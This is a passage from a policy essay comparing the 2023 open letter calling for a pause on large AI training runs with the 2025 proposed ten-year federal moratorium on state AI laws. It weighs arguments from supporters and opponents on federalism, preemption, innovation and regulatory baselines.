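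Later in the same discussion, LeCun said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was "product development" and no longer research. By his own distinction between research and products, the letter targeted something he was willing to let governments regulate. His real objection was to the timing. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he answered that a small-scale trial would have to reveal real harm, and that even then only the product in question should stop. He said that the first cars had poor brakes and no seatbelts, and that manufacturers and governments fixed those faults as they appeared.

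Ng thought the pause was impractical as well as harmful because labs and countries were competing too hard to slow down on request. He thought a government ban would be worse, calling it "really terrible innovation policy" because officials did not fully understand the technology. He preferred transparency, auditing and more spending on safety research. Brookings' *The Problems with a Moratorium on Training Large AI Systems* argues that opponents would immediately challenge a government moratorium in court. It also argues that the government lacked the staff and technical means to check compliance, so it would probably have to rely on companies to certify themselves. These are serious problems for the letter's fallback plan, which depended on governments stepping in quickly.

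Both men also thought human-level AI was decades away, and LeCun said that nobody can design seatbelts for a car that does not exist. That argument weakens as models become more capable. Ng's remarks on biology hold up better, and they perhaps put him closer to the other side than he intended. He approved of the containment rules that scientists adopted for genetic engineering in 1975, before any disaster, because the spread of an escaped pathogen might be impossible to reverse. So he accepted that a plausible and irreversible danger justifies precautions, but he rejected the pause because he found it implausible that an AI system could escape human control.

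### From a pause on AI to a pause on law

Thierer proposed the learning period on 29 May 2024 in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He opened by responding to calls to pause AI development, writing that "the pause most needed today is on overzealous regulatory proposals". Colorado's governor had signed the first comprehensive state AI law twelve days earlier, and California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Thierer wanted Congress to rule out a new general-purpose AI regulator, block new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and preempt state rules that interfered with a national market. He would have left the states some room in education, insurance and law enforcement.

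Thierer took the idea to Congress within a week. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), he asked the Joint Economic Committee for "patience and humility" in place of laws based on worst-case thinking. In April 2025 he sent a fuller version to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which voted on 14 May to approve the ten-year ban. Will Rinehart credits Thierer with the concept in AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025). The lobbyist who traced the provision to Andreessen Horowitz probably meant that the firm pushed for it, so the two accounts are compatible.

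Thierer supported the House text, although it differed from what he had proposed. He wanted to stop new AI rules at both the federal and the state level, while the House would have suspended existing state laws and left Congress and federal agencies free to make new rules. In 2024 he had also wanted Congress to order every federal agency to review how its current rules applied to AI. The House dropped that part, so nobody would have been required to study AI regulation during the moratorium.

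Thierer had described the learning period as a second-best solution from the start of the 2025 debate. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) wrote that Congress would ideally pass a full preemption law, but that it was unclear whether members could agree on what a federal AI policy should contain. A moratorium, he wrote, offered "a way out of this predicament". But the moratorium was supposed to give Congress time to agree on a policy, and Thierer proposed it because Congress might not be able to agree on one.

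Rinehart replied that as long as states are active, members of Congress can avoid hard decisions by pointing to them, and that a moratorium would take away that excuse. But it might also take away the industry's main reason to want a federal law, since companies would already be free of the state rules they disliked.

### Breathing space for small firms

The first benefit Thierer listed was "breathing space" for new kinds of AI, especially from small companies and open-source developers. Compliance weighs more heavily on small companies because much of its cost is fixed. A company has to pay lawyers to read a law and staff to document compliance whether it has ten employees or ten thousand. The International Center for Law and Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* concludes that differing state laws act as a barrier to entry and protect the largest companies from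 competition. It cites a projection that the lack of a uniform federal privacy law costs the US economy $98 billion to $112 billion a year. That projection covers only privacy, so it shows why people worry about a patchwork of state laws but not how much AI laws would cost.

Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move* tries to make the patchwork concrete with three bills then pending:

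- California's S.B. 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models.
- Rhode Island's S.B. 358 would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using their systems.
- New York's RAISE Act would have required developers of frontier models to write safety protocols and undergo annual audits.

These bills differ greatly, but as described they do not conflict, and a lab could have obeyed all three, so the complaint is really about their total cost. Even on cost, the New York bill is a poor example for small firms, since it was aimed at the most powerful models. In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, given to the House in May 2025, Thierer asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in "a dorm room or garage", who would not have been training a frontier model. Gregory Dickinson, a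 law professor, and Kevin Frazier, Thierer's co-author on the R Street guide, offer a partial reply in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025). They point out that legislators often identify the biggest models by the computing power used in training, and that more and more models pass any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

Supporters also complained that one large state could set the rules for everybody, because a national company has to satisfy the strictest state in which it operates. Thierer (2025), in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". This is hard to reconcile with the first complaint, because if every company follows California's rules, the rules are uniform. But a Texan who gets California's rules without having voted for them has a fair grievance, similar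 to the one the Institute raised in 2023 about unelected tech leaders.

### Time to find out which problems need rules

The learning period was also supposed to show legislators which problems needed new rules, and Ng came to support the moratorium on these grounds. A week after the budget bill passed, Ng (2025) wrote in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* that he was disappointed it didn't include the moratorium. He argued that when a technology is new, companies can exaggerate its dangers and persuade legislators to pass laws that hurt their competitors, but that regulators later learn enough to see through this. He thought ten years might have been "a step too far" and suggested a two-year ban on only the worst proposals. Rinehart preferred five years.

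Ng's best example was Texas, whose legislators began with an AI bill much like SB 1047 and scaled it back as they came to understand the technology. The Texans did learn, but they did so while writing a law, with no moratorium in place. A ban on enforcement would also have cut off evidence of what happens when a state applies an AI law. The National Retail Federation partly admitted this in a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. It wrote that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI", and in the same sentence backed a pause on enforcing their laws.

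Thierer and his allies recommend trial and error for technology but study before action for law. The Institute recommends the opposite, partly because a legislature can repeal a bad law. Dickinson and Frazier counter that statutes are "sticky" because companies reorganize around them and compliance staff acquire an interest in keeping them. They cite a California flammability rule for furniture that became a national standard in practice and spread potentially toxic flame retardants through American homes. The example shows that a state law can do lasting damage far beyond the state, but not that such damage compares with the loss of control over AI that the Institute fears. The camps disagree mostly about how likely they think that loss is.

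### Courts and general laws in the meantime

Supporters of the moratorium argued that it would not leave people unprotected, because generally applicable laws would have stayed in force. Frazier and Thierer quote Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". They also cite the Massachusetts attorney general, who advised in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws cover AI. Their statements are useful evidence because neither official was an ally of the industry. But both were asserting that they had authority over AI companies, which does not show that this authority is sufficient.

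Dickinson and Frazier explain how courts would fill the gap. Liability for defamation has never depended on whether a human composed the words, so a court can hold a company responsible if it keeps publishing falsehoods that its chatbot generates. When an autonomous machine injures someone, a judge can still ask whether the design was defective and the warnings adequate. Judges apply broad standards such as reasonable care to new facts, and lawsuits reveal failures that no legislator could have predicted. Dickinson and Frazier concede that the scale, speed and opacity of AI strain some of these doctrines, and would allow narrow, temporary statutes for dangers that are truly new.

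That account is persuasive for ordinary accidents but weaker for harms that are hard to trace, because people don't sue over harms they don't know about. Applicants rejected by a hiring program, for example, may never learn that it scored them. A disclosure rule would help, but one written for AI would be an AI-specific law.

Frazier and Thierer advised states to avoid such problems by writing technology-neutral laws. For example, they suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems". But the House text barred laws regulating automated decision systems as well as AI. In his statement for R Street, Thierer welcomed the moratorium as a limit on "backdoor AI regulation" through rules on those systems. To be safe, the state would have had to apply the same rules to human loan officers.

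### Interstate commerce

The last step in the argument is constitutional. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and Thierer holds that AI services cross state lines almost by nature. Courts can already strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, but he didn't want Congress to wait for them. In Lawfare, Frazier and Thierer (2025) quote Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue".

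Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI law, endorsed the moratorium a year later. In his signing statement, he had warned that a patchwork of state laws could deter competition and had asked Congress to act. Rinehart reports that Polis supported a suspension of several years so that Congress could write "a true 50-state solution".

Few people doubted that Congress could preempt state AI laws, but it was harder to say whether it should do so without replacing them. Frazier and Thierer argued that Congress had already done this in 1998, when it limited state taxes on the internet and left the field mostly unregulated.

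### State laws as the departure

All these arguments depend on the assumption that AI would otherwise develop under general law and that new state laws would change that. In his May 2025 testimony, Thierer framed this as a choice between a technology "born free" and one born into "a regulatory cage". He said the internet was born free and American companies came to lead the world. He asked why anyone would "abandon our winning formula" for Europe's, and later called the American approach "try-first" and the European one "regulate-first".

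Senator Ted Cruz appealed to the same history at a hearing on 8 May 2025, five days before the House committee took up the provision. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he contrasted "our history of entrepreneurial freedom" with "the command and control policies of Europe" and praised the light regulation of the internet under President Clinton. Citing a Democratic president let him present the moratorium as a return to an American tradition rather than a Republican invention.

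Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, used Colorado's AI law to make this argument. In a passage that AEI reprints, he noted that legislators had to specify that calculators and spellcheckers do not count as AI unless they become "a substantial factor in making a consequential decision". He implies that a law this broad covers software people have used for decades without needing permission. Frazier and Thierer described a country in which even a few states pass their own AI laws as an "alternative universe", although Colorado and other states had already passed some.

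The 1990s are a precedent for light regulation, but they don't make it the default. Congress chose that policy and passed statutes to carry it out, and Cruz himself described "a fork in the road", where neither path has already been taken. Europe's weaker technology sector doesn't prove that regulation was to blame, since Europe and the United States differ in many other ways, including their capital markets.

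### The same reasons for both pauses

The reasons given for the learning period closely match those for the pause letter, even in wording. The World Economic Forum's *Experts Explain What Is AI* reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, wanted a pause so that regulation could catch up with the technology. Two years later, a federation of regional technology councils asked the Senate for "breathing room to develop thoughtful, consistent federal standards". Rinehart praised the moratorium for putting "getting regulation right over getting it fast".

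| | Supporters of the pause letter | Supporters of the learning period |
|---|---|---|
| **What is moving too fast** | Labs in an "out-of-control race" | States that pass laws at what AEI's Rinehart called "breakneck speed" |
| **What people do not yet understand** | Systems that their own creators cannot "understand, predict, or reliably control" | A technology that Ng called "new and poorly understood" |
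| **What the time is for** | Society adapts and governments write rules | Small firms grow and policymakers find out which problems need rules |
| **What continues** | AI products already in use, and research below the frontier | Federal law and generally applicable state law |
| **Who should not decide for everyone** | "Unelected tech leaders" | Legislators in "Sacramento and Albany" |

Rotenberg and his colleagues had also used the phrase "breakneck speed," but to describe the tech industry. Both camps start from the observation that AI is moving quickly and nobody understands it well, but the Institute concludes that companies should wait, while Thierer concludes that legislators should.

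This exposes Thierer to the same charge of inconsistency that the Institute faces. In 2023 he argued that a pause would sacrifice benefits to avoid speculative dangers, and that society learns by trying things. A ten-year stop on state AI laws would also have sacrificed benefits, namely whatever protection the laws gave, to avoid a patchwork that mostly did not exist yet. Ng is open to the same charge because he dismissed a six-month pause as pointless in a decades-long project, then asked for a two-year pause on state laws.

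The charge is most damaging where it concerns "actual, rather than anticipated, problems", and by 2025 some problems were actual. Ng himself called a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography a good AI regulation. A state that responded with a civil law against such AI-generated images was doing what Thierer and his co-authors had recommended in 2023. The House text would have stopped the state from enforcing that law unless an exception applied.

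### Freedom as the default

The best reply is that a government uses force against people who have not yet harmed anyone when it bans a training run, but stops using force when it suspends a regulation. If people are free to act unless the state has a good reason to stop them, only the ban needs special justification. Thierer has long called this principle "permissionless innovation". In his version, set out in R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws deal with specific abuses. He often borrows the language of criminal justice. In his March 2024 *Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*, he objected that President Biden's executive order on AI treated new services as "guilty until proven innocent".

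Thierer applies this principle as consistently as the Institute applies its own, but the principle gives him no reason to object to a voluntary pause, which was the letter's first request. His only arguments against that request are the practical ones about lost benefits and China. The principle also allows the state to act against serious risks to other people, as Ng accepted for pathogens. And Congress would have been overruling elected state legislatures, so the moratorium was not simply a withdrawal of government. Thierer answers this objection by citing the Commerce Clause.

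A larger difficulty is that evidence can overcome a presumption of freedom, just as it can overcome a presumption of innocence, but it could not have overcome the ten-year ban. Even a state with proof that an AI product was hurting people, and that no general law covered the harm, would have had to wait for the ban to expire or for Congress to act.

Thierer and Frazier each endorsed a mechanism that fits the principle better than the moratorium does. In his 2024 essay, Thierer praised a provision of the Communications Act that gives anyone who opposes a new technology or service "the burden to demonstrate" that it is against the public interest, although he complained that regulators mostly ignore it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it based on the evidence, and say that such a clause "flips the burden of proof". Either device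 would have made the states justify their AI laws, whereas the moratorium would have suspended those laws whether or not the states could justify them.

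## The case against the state-law ban from people who had not backed the pause

State officials led much of the opposition to the state-law moratorium, and their argument did not draw on the pause letter. They held that states already had the power to protect their residents, so Congress had to justify taking that power away. Some other opponents wanted a federal law before any preemption, while others cared mainly about the harm AI products were already doing. At least one of these other opponents, the head of a leading AI lab, had also rejected a pause on training.

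### The states' power as the existing order

Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress in May 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a collection of criticism from Cantwell's side, they called the ban "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms". They added that some of the affected laws were many years old, which counts against the supporters' view of state AI laws as something new.

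On 3 June, 260 state legislators sent their own letter. MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, from all 50 states. The two lead signers came from South Carolina and South Dakota, not from the large Democratic states that supporters of the ban complained about. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *State lawmakers oppose proposed 10 year freeze on AI laws regulations* (2025) quotes their objection that the ban would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states". The legislators also thought states could respond to AI faster than Congress.

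Seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote to the Republican leaders of both chambers on 27 June, asking them to remove the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. They supported the rest of the bill and agreed that AI was the next front in industrial competition with China. But they thought the country could compete and still keep state laws such as Utah's disclosure law and Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people.

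The governors were defending states' power to regulate AI more than any particular law. Their argument would hold for a state that had passed no AI laws and wanted none, and it puts no burden of proof on AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's case, by contrast, holds only if AI is dangerous. But a state's right to regulate AI doesn't show that its regulations are good, so the governors' argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks most state AI laws are mistakes.

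Some opponents exaggerated. The governors wrote that the provision would strip states of the right to regulate AI "in any way", although states could still have applied their general laws. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, claimed the ban would block lawsuits over wrongful death and fraud. Most such suits rest on general law, which the ban's supporters meant to protect.

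The governors also called the provision "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned". An article in the National Law Review gives the supporters' answer by quoting James Madison, who complained in the 1780s that states were obstructing one another's trade, a problem the founders addressed with the Commerce Clause. The same article accepts that the founders left the states their "core police powers", their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. A rule against AI-generated sexual images looks much more like a use of those powers than an obstruction of interstate trade, though a rule on how a lab trains its models is harder to classify.

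### A federal bar with no federal rule

Many opponents worried less about federal power than about Congress using it to block state laws without putting federal rules in their place. The governors objected to waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations". The legislators, quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, pointed to "the long absence of federal action to address privacy and social media harms". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that often sides with business against regulation, complained that the ban blocked state laws "with no federal safeguards to replace them".

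Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican legislator in Texas, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Congress had long failed to pass laws on complicated technical subjects and was "still quite a ways away" from protecting his constituents. He concluded that the states should keep their laws. Thierer shared his doubt about Congress but wanted a moratorium because of it.

Past practice supports Capriglione's position. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. The practical reason they give is that writing the federal rule helps legislators decide which state powers to displace. The House wrote no such rule, which may be one reason its ban was so broad.

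They also cite a Supreme Court rule that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it regulates the private parties involved. Opponents could have used that rule to challenge the House's flat ban. The ban's defenders could have replied that it gave companies a federal right to operate free of state AI laws, much as the Airline Deregulation Act frees airlines from state rules on fares. The Senate's funding condition was probably safer, because Congress has more freedom to set conditions on money that states can turn down.

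Six attorneys general predicted a "regulatory vacuum" in a letter of 23 June, which the law firm Fox Rothschild summarizes. "Vacuum" is too strong, given the general and federal laws that Frazier and Thierer listed, but the ban would have stopped states from filling any gaps with AI-specific laws.

An opponent who objected only to the gap in regulation could accept preemption once Congress had passed a federal law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that fought the ban, said that displacing a targeted set of state laws was open to debate if a federal framework came with it. That bargain is harder to reconcile with the governors' argument, which appealed to the states' authority.

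### Whether one large state can set the rules

The governors had asked Congress to let the states act as "laboratories of democracy", and the moratorium's supporters used the phrase against them. In his September 2025 testimony, Thierer argued that the laboratories stop working when one or two large states in effect impose their standard on everyone. *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute making a similar point: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment."

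Thierer took the argument from Dan Burk, a law professor who had applied it to the early internet in 1997. Burk wrote that if every online company follows the strictest state's rules, other states cannot try lighter ones. California's rules would then apply in practice in Texas, even if Texas chose not to regulate. On this view, the ban would protect state autonomy. That makes the argument the best reply to the federalism case, which also rests on the value of state autonomy. Some Democrats were also uneasy. Thierer quotes Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, as saying that different rules in each state were not "a model for inspiring innovation".

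Fu and Phillips-Robins tested the claim against an earlier case. In 2014 Vermont required food companies to label genetically modified products. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that barred such state laws and set a much weaker national standard. No other state then had a labeling law in force, but about half of them were considering one, and most experts thought the foods posed no additional risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that Congress should override an outlier state only if its rule is flawed and could realistically become the national standard.

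Colorado's law was the nearest equivalent in AI. It requires developers to document and assess systems used for decisions about jobs, housing or health care, even if no one has yet suffered discrimination. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the law was arguably flawed, but other states weren't copying it. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas cut its own version down to a few modest rules, and Colorado delayed its law until June 2026.

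That evidence shows that other legislatures declined to copy Colorado. It doesn't fully rebut Burk's argument, because a company might follow Colorado's rules everywhere even if no other state adopted them. In 2025 nobody could observe whether companies would do that, since the law was not yet in force. Thierer's evidence was no better, because he counted pending AI measures, almost 50 in California and more than 130 in New York, and most bills never become law. The Vermont case also suggests that Congress can act quickly against a bad state law, which makes a ten-year ban in advance harder to justify.

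Opponents also doubted that differing state laws would be so burdensome. The six attorneys general wrote that states build on one another's laws and so end up with similar ones. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, partly supported this view. He said the patchwork of state privacy laws was "not ideal" but "manageable", because the laws share the same concepts. But he expected less agreement on AI, and thought differing state rules for frontier models would be "really damaging".

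Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, pointed out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local regulation. These examples are awkward because Congress has preempted many state rules on cars, food labels and medical products. They are more convincing when they note that AI companies already comply with European rules much stricter than anything the states had passed. That shows the largest companies can manage, but it doesn't help a start-up that sells only in the United States.

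### Amodei's objection to the order of events

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected both moratoria. On a podcast in October 2023, he said that stopping AI development, whether indefinitely or for a set period, made little sense to him. In June 2025, he opposed the ten-year ban in a New York Times essay. According to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, he argued that a patchwork of state rules was better than no regulation.

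In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that the ban would have "blocked any action without offering a federal alternative". He agreed with its supporters that one federal standard would be better than many state ones, but he wanted the states to keep acting until the federal standard existed, because AI was "moving so fast that we can't wait for Congress to act". Supporters of the pause had used the speed of AI as a reason to stop training, and supporters of the ban had used it as a reason to stop state legislation. Amodei wanted both to continue.

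He therefore supported California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. By June 2026 his company wanted much stronger rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block the release of dangerous models, and opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law at least that strong. Even then, Anthropic would leave the states free to regulate child safety, consumer protection and other matters outside the federal law.

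Reason replied that established companies often welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors. The suspicion is fair, but SB 53 is poor evidence for it, because the law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Reason's argument is stronger against the patchwork of state laws that Amodei was prepared to tolerate in the meantime, because other state laws had no such exemption and would have applied to small firms.

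### Rules for harms that had already happened

Other critics thought the pause letter was about the wrong dangers. It had warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered that falsehoods are easy to produce but hard to spread, and that a bigger problem was people trusting chatbots too much. For example, the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles on personal finance and later found errors in 41 of them.

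They made similar arguments about work and security. Companies had trained image generators on artists' work without paying them, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. Hackers could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential data. A pause on new models would address none of these problems. They also thought it would be hard to enforce, because a model in the same class as GPT-3 could by then run on a laptop.

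Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a pause would leave existing harms in place, but they were too quick to treat the next models as a distraction. They wrote that the security risks did not require a leap in capability, but by 2026 a more capable model had created a security risk. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

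Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their two co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, objected to the pause letter even though it cited their work. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

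All of this came two years before the state-law moratorium, but it implies a different starting point from either camp's. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended product safety and consumer protection rules tailored to each application. If a state had written such rules specifically for AI, the House text would have stopped it from enforcing most of them.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, applied similar reasoning to the ban. Its directors, Kak and Myers-West, described state AI laws as legislators' usual response when constituents get hurt. Two-thirds of the states had laws against deepfake pornography, they wrote, and half had laws on deceptive election material. At least eleven had introduced bills on health insurers that use AI to deny claims. They called these rules reasonable and easy to administer, and thought the states were still only "tinkering at the edges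 of the problem".

Supporters of the ban replied that most of these laws were redundant, and Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues this about AI laws on discrimination, child safety and housing. Chilson accepted that the ban might affect some rules requiring companies to tell customers they were talking to an AI, but he thought states could keep those rules by extending them to all similar systems, AI or not.

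That reply makes it hard to see how the moratorium could have delivered both the uniformity and the continued protection its supporters promised, except where general law is already much the same in every state. If states could keep their AI laws by rewording them, companies would still have faced different rules in each state. If they could not, people would have lost protections that general law didn't provide.

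### Lichfield's narrower moratorium

Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of Wired, proposed a compromise in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The moratorium would cover only state laws that constrain AI developers, and states could still regulate how people use AI. He compared rules for developers to telling GM and Ford what cars they can build, and rules on use to telling people how fast they can drive.

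He thought that only a tiny minority of state AI laws regulated developers. Most resembled the New Hampshire and Alabama laws against deepfakes in political campaigns, or an Illinois rule that bars employers from using AI hiring tools to infer an applicant's race from a zip code. He accepted that some were unnecessary, since racial discrimination in hiring was already illegal. But he wanted states to "legislate all they want" on uses of AI, because Congress would learn more from 50 experiments at once than from a decade of waiting. This is a good answer to the argument for a learning period, since the ban would have cut off this kind of evidence.

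The figures for 2024 mostly support his description. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws in 41 states. Twenty-two states had acted against AI-generated sexual imagery and 17 on political advertising, while many of the other laws only set up study groups or funded research. Only Colorado placed extensive requirements on developers. "Tiny minority" may not fit 2025, however. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* (2025) cites a study in which 69 percent of that year's state AI laws put no requirements on developers, which would mean that nearly a third did. That figure is secondhand, and the third includes laws with only minor requirements.

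His distinction also shows that the one-large-state argument is strongest for rules on training. A company can add a disclosure only for customers in Utah, but it can't easily train a separate model for each state, because training costs so much and serving another customer costs so little. If California regulates training, people everywhere get the resulting model. Fu and Phillips-Robins also thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development, where the federal government has expertise that the states lack.

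### How well the car comparison works

Governments do tell GM and Ford what they can build. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the industry fought those limits, then treated California as a special case. Carmakers asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965 and preempted state rules in 1967, but let California seek permission to keep stricter limits.

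This history supports Lichfield's view that design rules should be national. It doesn't support a moratorium on state rules, because Congress had provided for federal emissions rules before it displaced the states'. The industry also wanted federal rules because states were acting, and a moratorium in 1962 would have removed that pressure. Carmakers were, in the end, able to work with two standards.

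The comparison is also weak because a car's maker and its driver are different people, so a speed limit leaves the manufacturer alone. The company that develops a chatbot often operates it too, so a rule about what the chatbot may tell a child governs both its use and its design. The Illinois rule applies to employers, but an employer who buys a hiring tool depends on the vendor to make sure it doesn't infer race. New York's frontier AI bill would have barred companies from releasing in the state any model that posed an "unreasonable" risk. Although that rule was about release, companies would have had to follow it when they designed and tested the model.

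Courts would have had to decide which category such laws fell into, so a narrow moratorium would have led to lawsuits too. But it would have put far fewer laws in doubt than the House text did, since a ban on election deepfakes or AI-generated sexual images clearly concerns how AI is used.

Thierer moved toward the same division after the Senate vote. In his September testimony, he called the distinction between development and use "a useful way" to divide federal and state roles. He asked Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models and put federal bodies in charge of their safety, which partly answers the complaint that nothing would replace the state rules. But he wanted states to police harmful uses mainly through general laws, while Lichfield would have let them write as many AI-specific laws as they liked.

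The people most worried about catastrophe would get the least from this compromise. It would protect laws on deepfakes and hiring, and suspend the safety rules for frontier developers that matter most to the Future of Life Institute. Many state officials didn't want it either. In June 2026, legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose a draft bill that would have barred only state laws on the development of AI models, and only for three years (Office of Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

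## What each moratorium would have frozen

Almost everyone in the two debates was defending something that already existed, but no policy could have preserved everything they defended. The Future of Life Institute wanted to give society time with the AI it had. Thierer wanted AI to keep developing under general law, and the governors wanted to keep their states' power to legislate.

The status quo could mean the AI systems in use, the rate at which companies develop new ones, the laws in force, or the power to make new laws. Keeping all four is hard, because companies keep developing systems and legislatures keep passing laws. Keeping GPT-4 as the most capable model requires stopping the labs from training a better one, and keeping state law as it stood in May 2025 requires stopping legislatures from adding to it.

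*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), a philosophy paper about raising human intelligence, distinguishes two meanings of "status quo". It can mean the current value of some quantity or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two are the same when the quantity is stable, but AI capability was rising quickly in March 2023, and so was the number of state AI laws in May 2025.

### The proposals against each baseline

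| Baseline | Pause letter | Learning period, as Thierer proposed it | House text of the state-law moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI systems in use** | No change, with GPT-4 as the upper limit | Companies could replace them with more powerful ones | Companies could replace them with more powerful ones |
| **Rate of development** | A halt at the frontier, no change below it | No change | No change, or faster where state rules would have slowed it |
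| **Laws in force** | No change from the halt itself | No change | No enforcement of most AI-specific state laws for 10 years; no change to federal or generally applicable law |
| **Power to make new laws** | No change | A stop on many new AI rules, federal and state | States could pass AI-specific laws but not enforce most of them; no change for Congress |

The pause letter has the most "no change" entries because the halt itself would have affected only the rate of development. This count overstates how much of the status quo the letter would have kept, since the Institute also wanted governments to write a great deal of new law during the pause. Many of the letter's opponents most wanted to protect the rate of development. The House text would have protected that rate but changed both legal baselines.

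OpenAI had also proposed a milder way to change the rate. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute quoted in its letter, OpenAI called for independent review and suggested that the most advanced labs might one day "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute", meaning the computing power that goes into new models. Under such a limit, each model could still be larger than the last, though by a smaller margin. The Institute replied that the time had come for both measures, but in the next paragraph it asked for no growth at all.

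For the states, losing the power to pass new laws would have been as serious as losing existing ones. In a PolitiFact article, Tuquero (2025) quotes Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who said that a ten-year ban would keep states from responding to harms "that we're not even aware of yet". His objection applies equally to Thierer's learning period, even though it would have left existing law in place.

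### GPT-4 as an eight-day-old baseline

The pause letter set its limit just above GPT-4, which had been public for eight days. Someone strictly defending the status quo would have set the limit lower, at the systems people had already adapted to. Schools, employers and courts had hardly begun to react to GPT-4, and they would have spent the six months adjusting to it. The pause would have held the capability of the best model steady, but not the number of people using it or the effects on their work.

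Leaving GPT-4 in use fits poorly with the letter's own evidence. The Future of Life Institute wrote that contemporary systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and its footnote for that claim cites two papers, both about GPT-4. The letter's questions about propaganda and lost jobs came immediately afterward. If those were the main dangers, the Institute had reason to ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, or at least to limit access to it. Leaving it in use makes more sense if the main danger was loss of control, which the Institute associated with larger models that nobody had yet built.

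The Institute also needed the labs to agree, and a lab can more easily agree to pause further development than to give up a product.

### The rollback in the House text

Thierer's learning period applied only to new rules, but the House text would also have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific laws they had already passed, leaving less state AI regulation in force than before.

The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* reports that the ban would have blocked enforcement of more than 20 California laws signed the year before. California's privacy agency told Congress that the ban "could rob millions of Americans of rights they already enjoy". For example, Californians could have lost the right to opt out when businesses use automated decision-making. That right is based on privacy protections that the state's voters approved in 2020.

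The California figure is probably somewhat high for the bill the House passed. The Markup was writing about the committee's version, and IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* notes that the House later exempted state laws imposing criminal penalties. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute also thought one exception could reasonably be read to save state privacy law, although she did not trust the courts to read it that way. Still, *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) concludes that the House version would have blocked enforcement of virtually any state or local AI regulation.

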